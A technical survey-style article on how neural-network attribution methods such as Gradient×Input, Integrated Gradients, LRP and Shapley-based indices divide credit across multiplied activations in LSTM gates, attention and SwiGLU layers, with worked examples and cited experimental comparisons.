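# Attribution through multiplied activations in LSTMs, attention and gated MLPs

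## Where networks multiply activations, and what attribution asks

Attribution methods divide a neural network's output among its inputs or internal parts, giving each a score for how much it contributed. The inputs are usually pixels in an image classifier and tokens (words or word fragments) in a language model. The output can be any single number the network computes, such as its score for the label "cat" or the difference between its scores for two candidate next words. A developer can use attribution scores to debug a model, and a doctor can use them to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

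When a network only adds up its inputs, credit for the total is easy to divide among them. Many networks also multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no single natural way to divide credit for their product. Such products occur in the gates of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which read a sequence one step at a time), in the attention heads of transformers (the architecture of current language models), and in the gated feed-forward layers that many recent transformers use.

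### Why sums are easy

A linear layer computes

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

The weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ stay fixed after training, and only the inputs $x_i$ vary. Input $i$ adds exactly $w_i x_i$ to the total, so $w_i x_i$ is its contribution. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives this transparency as a main reason scientists use linear models so widely.

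Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the point with a model that predicts capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where the investments are $x_1 = \$100{,}000$ and $x_2 = \$1{,}000$. The first investment contributes \$105,000 of the predicted \$115,000, and the second contributes \$10,000. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, rank the investments in the opposite order because they measure the return on an additional dollar rather than each investment's contribution to the total. Removing the first investment would lower the prediction by \$105,000, which is also the score from multiplying its weight by its input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the attribution methods they compare, including all those defined below, match the effect of removing any set of inputs only if the model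 behaves linearly, and that the methods all agree in this case.

### The products

An LSTM keeps a running memory, the cell state $c_t$, and updates it at each time step $t$. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write the update as

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $z_t$ holds the new content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. Each gate is a sigmoid, a function with values between 0 and 1, of a weighted sum of the current input $x_t$ and the previous output $y_{t-1}$. The new content $z_t$ is a function, usually tanh, of another weighted sum of the same two vectors.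 In a product of this sort the factor that controls how much passes is the gate, and the factor that carries the content is the signal.

Attention lets each position in a sequence collect information from other positions. In the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, the network multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Position $j$ then computes

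$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{s_{i'j}}}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i a_{ij} v_i$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at $j$ matches the key at $i$, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vector. The softmax in the middle formula turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) point out in *XAI for Transformers* that a token therefore affects $y_j$ in two ways: directly through its value, and indirectly through the weights. Because the softmax denominator sums over all positions, changing one key also shifts the weight on every other token.

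Between attention layers, a transformer has feed-forward layers, or MLPs, that process each position separately. The older kind applies a simple function to a weighted sum, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced this step with a product of two projections of the same vector $x$. The variant called SwiGLU is

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

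and a third matrix maps $h$ back to the model's usual width. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual names of the three matrices, the gate, up and down projections. SiLU is itself a product, so each entry of $h$ multiplies three numbers that all come from $x$.

The table lists every multiplication in these formulas whose factors both depend on the input.

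| Place | Product | Source of the factors |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, new content | $i_t \odot z_t$ | both from $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ |
| LSTM, old memory | $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ | gate from $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$; memory from earlier steps, which also shaped $y_{t-1}$ |
| LSTM, output | $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | gate from $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$; memory from these and $c_{t-1}$ |
| Attention, score | $q_j \cdot k_i$ | tokens $j$ and $i$; one and the same token when $i = j$ |
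| Attention, mixing | $a_{ij} v_i$ | value from token $i$; weight from token $j$ and every token it attends to, $i$ included |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)$ | both from $x$ |
| Inside SiLU | $z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ | both from the single number $z$ |

Normalization layers in transformers add one more input-dependent factor, because they divide activations by a measure of their own spread, such as the standard deviation.

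The gated MLP is the newest of these designs and the least understood. In Shazeer's experiments, models of equal size and compute learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Their log-perplexity on unseen text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A bilinear layer, which multiplies the two projections without applying any other function, reached 1.648, so multiplication alone accounted for about 70% of the gain. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still called the reasons poorly understood. The design spread anyway. The dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU and Gemma uses the close relative GEGLU, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

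### The basic attribution methods

Write $f(x)$ for the output under study and $R_i$ for the score of input $i$. The most direct method is leave-one-out, also called occlusion, which removes one input and measures the change:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

For text, one can set a word's vector to zero or delete the word. The score is easy to interpret, but the method requires running the network again for every input.

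Gradient×Input needs only one forward and one backward pass:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Attribution from the gradient at the input treats the network as linear around that input, and it goes wrong where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the rise even though it is the only input.

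Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average derivative, one half, by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. In practice, the method takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. The user also has to choose the baseline, typically a black image or an all-zero word vector, and the scores depend on that choice.

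Integrated Gradients scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This is a form of conservation, the requirement that the scores add up to the output being explained. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) imposes conservation at every layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output value itself, call it relevance, and pass it backward one layer at a time. For a layer with $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the most common redistribution rule is the epsilon rule:

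$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum. Suppose a unit with relevance 10 and no bias received 3 from one input and −1 from another. Then $z_j = 2$ and, ignoring $\epsilon$, the inputs receive relevance of 15 and −5. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the scores from becoming very large when the terms nearly cancel, but it absorbs a little relevance. The bias also absorbs relevance. If the same unit had a bias of 2, half of its relevance would go to the bias instead of the inputs. Activation functions such as ReLU pass relevance through unchanged.

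Conservation alone does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear model, dividing its output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The scores sum to the output, but they all have the same sign as the output, even for inputs whose terms have the opposite sign. Bach and colleagues therefore describe LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy.

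These methods are closer to one another than they look. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule gives the same scores as Gradient×Input in a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. Ali and colleagues use the connection in the other direction and rewrite Gradient×Input as a rule for passing relevance from a layer's outputs $y_j$ to its inputs:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i \, (\partial y_j / \partial x_i)}{y_j} \, R_j$$

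In this form one can check, layer by layer, where a gradient method creates or loses relevance.

This agreement does not extend to products. The LRP rules of Bach and colleagues apply directly when a unit computes a function of a sum with one separate term per input, and a gate multiplied by a signal does not have that form. Ancona and colleagues explicitly exclude multiplicative units from their unified treatment. They also found that the epsilon rule breaks down with sigmoids, because a sigmoid outputs one half when its input is zero, so the ratio of output to input is unbounded near zero. LSTM gates are sigmoids, so the rule has trouble with the gate even before the multiplication. LRP therefore needs an additional rule for products, which someone has to choose. Gradient methods get their rule from calculus, which guarantees that two networks computing the same function receive the same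 scores (implementation invariance). Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP lacks this guarantee.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Human judgment is a poor test of faithfulness. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favor heatmaps that fit their expectations, even when another map reflects the network better. Researchers instead test faithfulness with interventions and tasks with known answers.

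The deletion test removes inputs in order of their scores, highest first, and tracks the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarize the curve as the average drop over $L$ removals:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, and the angle brackets average over images. The experiment used 5,040 images from each of three collections and overwrote 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, about 16% of its area, with random values. LRP produced the largest drops on all three collections. On one collection, maps based on the size of the gradient did worse than a random order.

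The insertion test instead starts from an empty input and adds the highest-scoring parts first. A good explanation makes the output rise quickly. *RISE* (2018) proposed insertion and deletion together, but the two tests can favor different methods. In the time-series experiments of *TimeREISE* (2022), the paper's own method did best on deletion, while noisy, spiky gradient maps were better suited to insertion.

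Sundararajan and colleagues describe a weakness in both tests. An image full of random patches resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what the removed pixels contributed. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

Another approach compares the sizes of scores and measured effects. Ancona and colleagues remove random sets of $n$ inputs, one hundred sets for each $n$, and correlate the drop in output with the sum of the removed inputs' scores. With $n = 1$, this correlates the scores with leave-one-out effects. The correlation cannot be perfect at every $n$ for a network that multiplies activations, because one number per input cannot represent how inputs act together. For internal parts, researchers often measure effects by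 activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a different input.

Tasks with known answers can test attributions without damaging the input. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with one memory cell and 17 parameters to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. In subtraction, the first number's score should rise with its value, the second number's score should fall as its value rises, and all other positions should score zero. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explained why a language model preferred a singular or plural verb in 29,000 natural sentences. The known answer is the verb's subject. This test is more realistic but less certain, since other words can also help a model choose the right verb form.

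These tests measure different things, so a method can do best on one and fail another. On a small digit classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that deleting the pixels ranked highest by leave-one-out lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had lowered it more. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each pixel while all the others remain, so it misses pixels that can substitute for one another.

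The contrast was sharper for LSTMs. When Arras and colleagues deleted up to five words from movie reviews, leave-one-out was among the best methods and beat Gradient×Input. But when a one-cell network did subtraction, leave-one-out put only 25% of its total score on the two numbers that mattered, while Gradient×Input put 98% there. The subtraction result deserves more weight as a check on accuracy because the right answer is known exactly, but we can learn little about large networks from it.

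The order of attribution methods can change with the measure or the model, even on a single task. In the verb experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, Gradient×Input came first at giving each token's score the right sign, but its 0.512 was barely above the 0.501 of random scores. On how high the subject ranked, it scored 0.407, compared with 0.326 for random scores and 0.814 for the best method. The size of the plain gradient ranked the subject best on the base-size BERT model, at 0.718, but scored 0.366 on Llama-3.2-1B, close to chance.

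## Dividing credit for a single product

If a gate $a = 0.9$ multiplies a signal $b = 2$, the output $f = ab$ is 1.8. Setting either factor to zero makes the output zero. Attribution methods still assign a separate number to each factor, and they give three different answers.

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | $ab = 1.8$ | $ab = 1.8$ | 3.6 |
| Leave-one-out | $ab = 1.8$ | $ab = 1.8$ | 3.6 |
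| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | $ab/2 = 0.9$ | $ab/2 = 0.9$ | 1.8 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | $ab/2 = 0.9$ | $ab/2 = 0.9$ | 1.8 |
| LRP, equal-split rule | $ab/2 = 0.9$ | $ab/2 = 0.9$ | 1.8 |
| LRP, signal-take-all rule | 0 | $ab = 1.8$ | 1.8 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a version for models with a baseline. It switches the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, in random order, and credits each input with the average change its switch causes. For a product $ab$ with both baselines at zero, switching the first factor changes nothing and switching the second adds $ab$. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets $ab/2$.

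Integrated Gradients gives the same split. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to the input, the product's derivative with respect to $a$ is $\alpha b$. The average of this derivative along the path is $b/2$, and multiplying by $a$ gives its attribution, $ab/2$.

The last two rows of the table are LRP rules. The equal-split rule gives each factor half of the product's relevance, and the signal-take-all rule gives all of it to the signal.

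### Counting the product twice

The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so Gradient×Input gives $a$ a score of $ab$, and by the same reasoning it gives $b$ a score of $ab$. The product counts twice. Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions covers the general case. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. Differentiating $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$ with respect to $t$ and then setting $t = 1$ gives

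$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x)$$

If a function is homogeneous of degree $k$, its Gradient×Input scores sum to $k$ times its output. A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, so its scores sum to the output, while a product of $k$ inputs has degree $k$. The degree doubles with each layer that multiplies two linear functions of the layer before, so after ten such layers the scores sum to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the output. For homogeneous functions, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals Gradient×Input divided by $k$.

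Gradient×Input can rank inputs wrongly when only part of the output passes through a product, because it inflates some scores and not others. If every score were too large by the same factor, their order would not change. Let $f = ab + c$ with $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 6$. The output is 12, and $c$ supplies half of it. Gradient×Input gives 6 to each input, so $c$ gets only a third of the credit. Integrated Gradients gives 3 to $a$, 3 to $b$ and 6 to $c$. Transformers mix the two kinds of path at every layer, because residual connections add a layer's input to its output.

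Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found this doubling in Mamba, a family of sequence models whose blocks multiply their main output by a gate computed from the same input. The paper's repair treats half of the product as a constant in the backward pass:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[ab]_{\text{const}}$$

The output is unchanged, but the derivative with respect to $a$ is now $b/2$, so Gradient×Input gives $ab/2$ to each factor, as the equal-split rule does. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and an image model of the same family, the plain Gradient×Input scores summed to a value far from the output. With this change and similar ones for other components, the sum was close to the output, and biases accounted for most of the remaining gap.

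Arras and colleagues show that the signal-take-all rule can also be written in gradient form, as Gradient×Input with the gate held constant. The derivative with respect to the gate is then zero, and the signal receives all of $ab$.

DeepLIFT is designed for conservation but can still count a product twice. It replaces the derivative of each activation function with the function's average slope between a baseline and the actual input. Ancona and colleagues found that it gave no meaningful results on recurrent networks with gates, and illustrated the failure with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. DeepLIFT uses average slopes for the two ReLUs but still uses the ordinary derivative for the multiplication. With a zero baseline, each input therefore receives credit for the whole output whenever the output is positive.

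### How the baseline changes the split

The even split under Integrated Gradients depends on the zero baseline. For a general baseline $(a_0, b_0)$, the second factor has the value $b_0 + \alpha(b - b_0)$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, and this is also the derivative with respect to $a$. Therefore

$$R_a = (a - a_0)\int_0^1 \big(b_0 + \alpha(b - b_0)\big)\,d\alpha = \frac{(a - a_0)(b + b_0)}{2}$$

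and, by symmetry,

$$R_b = \frac{(b - b_0)(a + a_0)}{2}$$

The two scores sum to $ab - a_0 b_0$, as conservation requires. The next table shows the scores for $a = 0.9$ and $b = 2$. The output at the baseline is zero in each row, so the two scores always sum to 1.8.

| Baseline $(a_0, b_0)$ | Meaning | Gate's score | Signal's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | gate closed, no signal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
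| $(0.5, 0)$ | gate half open, no signal | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| $(0.9, 0)$ | gate as it is, no signal | 0 | 1.8 |
| $(1, 0)$ | gate fully open, no signal | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| $(0, 2)$ | gate closed, signal as it is | 1.8 | 0 |

The gate's score can range from the full output to a negative number. It is negative in the fourth row because the actual gate lets through less of the signal than a fully open gate would. The third row gives the same result as the signal-take-all rule, so that rule measures how much output the signal adds at the gate's present setting.

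The same rule also follows from a zero baseline and a different path. Sundararajan and colleagues define a class of methods that integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, all of which conserve the total and are implementation invariant. If the path first opens the gate and then raises the signal, the gate changes while the signal is still zero, so the gate receives no credit. The straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. This symmetry is a good reason to use the straight line when nothing distinguishes the factors, but a weaker reason when one of them is a gate.

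The effect of the baseline is easiest to see by splitting the change in output into three terms:

$$ab - a_0b_0 = (a - a_0)\,b_0 + (b - b_0)\,a_0 + (a - a_0)(b - b_0)$$

The first term is the effect of changing $a$ alone, the second is the effect of changing $b$ alone, and the third appears only when both change. Integrated Gradients gives each factor its own term plus half of the joint term. If leave-one-out resets a factor to its baseline value instead of zero, it gives each factor its own term plus the whole joint term, and so counts the joint term twice. With a zero baseline, the first two terms vanish and the joint term is the entire output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, call such joint terms synergies and prove that, under four modest axioms, every function has exactly one decomposition of this kind. Many game-theoretic attribution methods differ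 only in how they distribute the synergies.

In a real network, the user usually sets a baseline for the input, and the network computes the gate and signal baselines from it. With an all-zero input and no bias, a sigmoid gate is 0.5 and a SiLU gate is 0, so the same input baseline can correspond to the second row of the table in one architecture and the first row in another.

The choice between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value matters less here. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two agree on a product of any number of inputs, for any baseline. For three factors, both give

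$$R_1 = (x_1 - x_1')\left[\frac{x_2x_3 + x_2'x_3'}{3} + \frac{x_2x_3' + x_2'x_3}{6}\right]$$

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients also agree on sums of such products and functions of single inputs. This includes a bilinear layer, whose output contains only terms of the form $x_i x_j$ and $x_i^2$. They disagree when an input appears more than once in a product with other inputs. For $x_1 x_2^2$ and a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives each input half, while Integrated Gradients gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the extreme example $x_1^{100}x_2$, where Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value still gives it half. They find the Integrated Gradients split more equitable. This disagreement matters for networks because the factors of a gate or an attention head often contain the same inputs.

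The Shapley value also depends on how one removes an input. A common version averages the model's output over the training examples that match the remaining inputs, instead of switching the removed input to a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this version can credit inputs the model ignores, as it did for a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. If none of the explained example's input values occur elsewhere in the data, all inputs get the same score, whatever the model computes.

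*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows a more general limit on what scores with a baseline can reveal. It covers methods whose scores sum to the change in output and are linear in the model, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising or falling with a feature. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no test that uses only the scores can do better than guessing, because the model's behavior elsewhere, between the baseline and the input, can produce any scores.

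### Three factors and the order of multiplication

With three factors, the equal-split rule has a further problem. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, take $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$, with a product of 24. A network can compute this product in two ways:

- As $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$. The rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6. The scores are 6, 6 and 12.
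- As $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$. The rule gives 12 to $x_1$ and 12 to the product $x_2x_3$. The scores are 12, 6 and 6.

The function, its output and its gradients are the same in both cases, so the rule violates implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 to each factor regardless of the brackets, and leave-one-out gives 24 to each. The distortion grows in longer chains. If a network multiplies ten factors one after another, the equal-split rule gives half the relevance to the last factor and 1/512 to each of the first two.

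The signal-take-all rule avoids this problem. If $x_3$ is the signal and the other two factors are gates, $x_3$ receives 24 under both groupings, because the rule amounts to taking the derivative with the gates held constant. The result still depends on which factor someone chooses as the signal.

You and colleagues then tested whether the problem appears in a trained network. They examined the equal-split rule from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), a variant of LRP for transformers. Standard attention applies a softmax between its two matrix products, so the products cannot simply be regrouped. Without the softmax, attention is the product $QK^\top V$ of the query, key and value matrices, which a network can compute as $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. The experiment used two such networks with the same weights, one for each grouping. Both classified images of handwritten digits,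 shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. For each image, You and colleagues correlated the two networks' pixel scores with each other and with leave-one-out scores.

| Method | Correlation between the two networks | With leave-one-out, first network | With leave-one-out, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
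| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The 0.79 is clear evidence against the equal-split rule. The two networks compute the same function, so any difference between their scores comes from the order of multiplication. The size of the effect in ordinary transformers is still unknown because the test required removing the softmax.

The correlations with leave-one-out are harder to interpret. Leave-one-out gives every factor of a product the full output, so a method that divides the output must disagree with it somewhat. You and colleagues also rescaled each image's scores to sum to 1 before correlating. This reverses every sign when the original sum is negative, so the minus sign in Integrated Gradients' correlation of −0.37 calls for some caution. Still, the result shows that implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with the effects of removing inputs. You and colleagues suggest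 treating a larger block of attention as one unit in the backward pass, so that the order of multiplication inside it no longer matters, but they leave developing such a rule to future work. Their tests on the language model BERT mainly concern the softmax.

### Why one score per factor is not enough

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves the stronger result that no method that scores individual features can faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs. The proof assumes that each input is either 0 or 1 and gets a single score, and that the predicted effect of removing a set of inputs is the sum of their scores. An explanation is faithful if this prediction is right for every possible set. Inputs are "correlated" here if they are multiplied together in the same term, even if they are statistically independent.

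The case of two factors is small enough to work out by hand. Let $a = b = 1$. Removing $a$, removing $b$ or removing both lowers the output by 1. For scores $R_a$ and $R_b$ the total error is

$$|1 - R_a| + |1 - R_b| + |1 - R_a - R_b|$$

This sum of errors cannot be less than 1. All three methods reach that minimum, but their errors fall on different removals. Leave-one-out gives scores of 1 and 1, which predict each single removal correctly but are off by 1 for removing both. Integrated Gradients gives one half to each, which is correct for removing both but off by one half for each single removal. The signal-take-all rule gives 0 to the gate and 1 to the signal, so its only error is 1, for removing the gate.

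You, Qu and colleagues computed the smallest possible total error for products of up to 20 inputs and fitted an exponential curve to it. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues. The total grows largely because it is summed over all subsets of inputs. Each added input doubles the number of subsets but multiplies the fitted error by only about 1.94. At 20 inputs, the error is roughly 185,000 over about a million subsets, or 0.18 per subset, for an output of 1. The result rules out exact scores, but it does not show that the typical error grows with the number of inputs.

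The theory also shows a weakness of insertion tests. A product stays at zero until the last factor is inserted, so an explanation that scores every factor zero is correct for every subset except the complete one. You, Qu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the insertion error for a sum of two products that share some inputs.

Scoring groups of inputs removes the error. For $ab$, one score of 1 for the group $\{a, b\}$ is enough, if removing either input counts as removing the whole group. You, Qu and colleagues prove that a polynomial needs at most one group for each of its terms.

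### Giving the credit to the pair

When every term has at most two factors, each group is a single input or a pair. Several methods score pairs, but not all of them give the whole of $ab$ to the pair.

Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores. It asks how much input $j$ contributed to the score of input $i$:

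$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x_i')(x_j - x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

This formula holds for $i \neq j$. An input's main effect is its Integrated Gradients score minus its pair scores. For $ab$ with a zero baseline, the second derivative is 1 and the double integral is 1/4, so the pair gets $ab/4$ in each order, or $ab/2$ in total. Each factor keeps a main effect of $ab/4$. The scores sum to $ab$, but half of a purely joint effect still goes to single inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to this and propose a corrected version that assigns single and pairwise synergies directly.

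The Shapley value has several extensions to pairs. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), the first, from 1999, dropped the requirement that the scores sum to the output. For the product $ab$, it assigns $ab$ to the pair and the usual $ab/2$ to each factor, so the total is again $2ab$. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restored the requirement. When it covers single inputs and pairs, it assigns all of $ab$ to the pair and nothing to either factor alone. With a general baseline, its scores are exactly the three terms of the decomposition above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents Integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of this index, but the two differ even on the simplest product.

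| Method, zero baseline | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | $ab/4$ | $ab/4$ | $ab/2$ | $ab$ |
| Shapley interaction index (1999) | $ab/2$ | $ab/2$ | $ab$ | $2ab$ |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 0 | $ab$ | $ab$ |

Pairwise scores can't separately represent the joint effect of three factors, so the methods have to divide it again. For $2 \times 3 \times 4$, the Shapley-Taylor index limited to pairs gives 8 to each of the three pairs. Integrated Hessians gives each pair about 5.3 and each single factor about 2.7.

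Scoring pairs of inputs can distinguish cases that receive identical single-input scores. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same scores when both inputs were off as when both were on. In the formula $a + b - 2ab$, all terms are 0 when both inputs are off, but when both are on, each input contributes 1 alone and the pair contributes −2. Integrated Hessians detected this negative interaction. It also found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a transformer that correctly classified the sentiment of "this movie was not bad". A simpler network that misclassified the sentence relied mostly on negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

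Integrated Hessians cannot detect interactions in ReLU networks, because these networks are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. To get around this, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation after training. Multiplications do not need to be replaced, since the second derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ is 1 everywhere.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, which is also far too many to read. Exact Shapley-Taylor scores require running the model on every subset of inputs, so the time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Janizek and colleagues timed the alternatives on a five-layer network and 1,000 examples. With 500 input features, even a rough estimate of the 1999 index, from 200 random samples, would have taken about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians was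 slower than its competitors with few features but scaled better, because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel. In a simulated task with ten features and known interactions, it identified the most important pairs faster than every other method except the sampled Shapley index, which needed much more computation.

BiLRP takes advantage of a special structure to reduce the cost. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it for models that process two inputs separately and compare the resulting vectors with a dot product. In principle, BiLRP passes relevance backward from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons in the layer below. In practice, as *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) explains, one can run ordinary LRP once for each element of the dot product and combine the results with a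 matrix multiplication:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_i(\phi_m)\, R_{i'}(\phi'_m)$$

Here $\phi_m$ and $\phi'_m$ are the $m$-th entries of the two vectors, and $R_i(\phi_m)$ is the relevance of feature $i$ for that entry. If ordinary LRP conserves each entry, the pair scores sum to the dot product, and no credit goes to single features. The number of LRP passes depends on the length of the vectors, not the number of feature pairs. The result still has one score per pair, and the study of historical sources pooled its explanations over regions of 15 by 15 pixels. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes the same approach for models that compare texts, and a variant that replaces the LRP passes with gradients integrated along a path.

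## Gates in recurrent networks

An LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal three times at every time step, so relevance passes through many products back to the first word of a text. Researchers have tried four LRP rules for these products. In the table, $g$ and $s$ are the gate and signal values, and $R$ is the relevance of their product. The last column shows how each rule divides a relevance of 1 when $g = 0.9$ and $s = -0.8$.

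| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example (gate, signal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R$ | 0, 1 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | 9, −8 |
| Absolute-proportional | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | 0.53, 0.47 |
| Equal split | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | 0.5, 0.5 |

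All four rules conserve relevance. The proportional rule comes from research on machine translation and copies the form of the epsilon rule, but it divides by $g+s$, a sum that the LSTM never computes. When the signal is negative, this sum can be close to zero, which makes the two shares large and opposite in sign. In a test on movie reviews, Arras and colleagues had to stabilize the denominator with a constant of 0.2, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. The absolute-proportional rule avoids this problem but still compares two numbers that mean different things. A gate of 0.99 receives 91% of the relevance when the signal is 0.1, simply because the gate is open.

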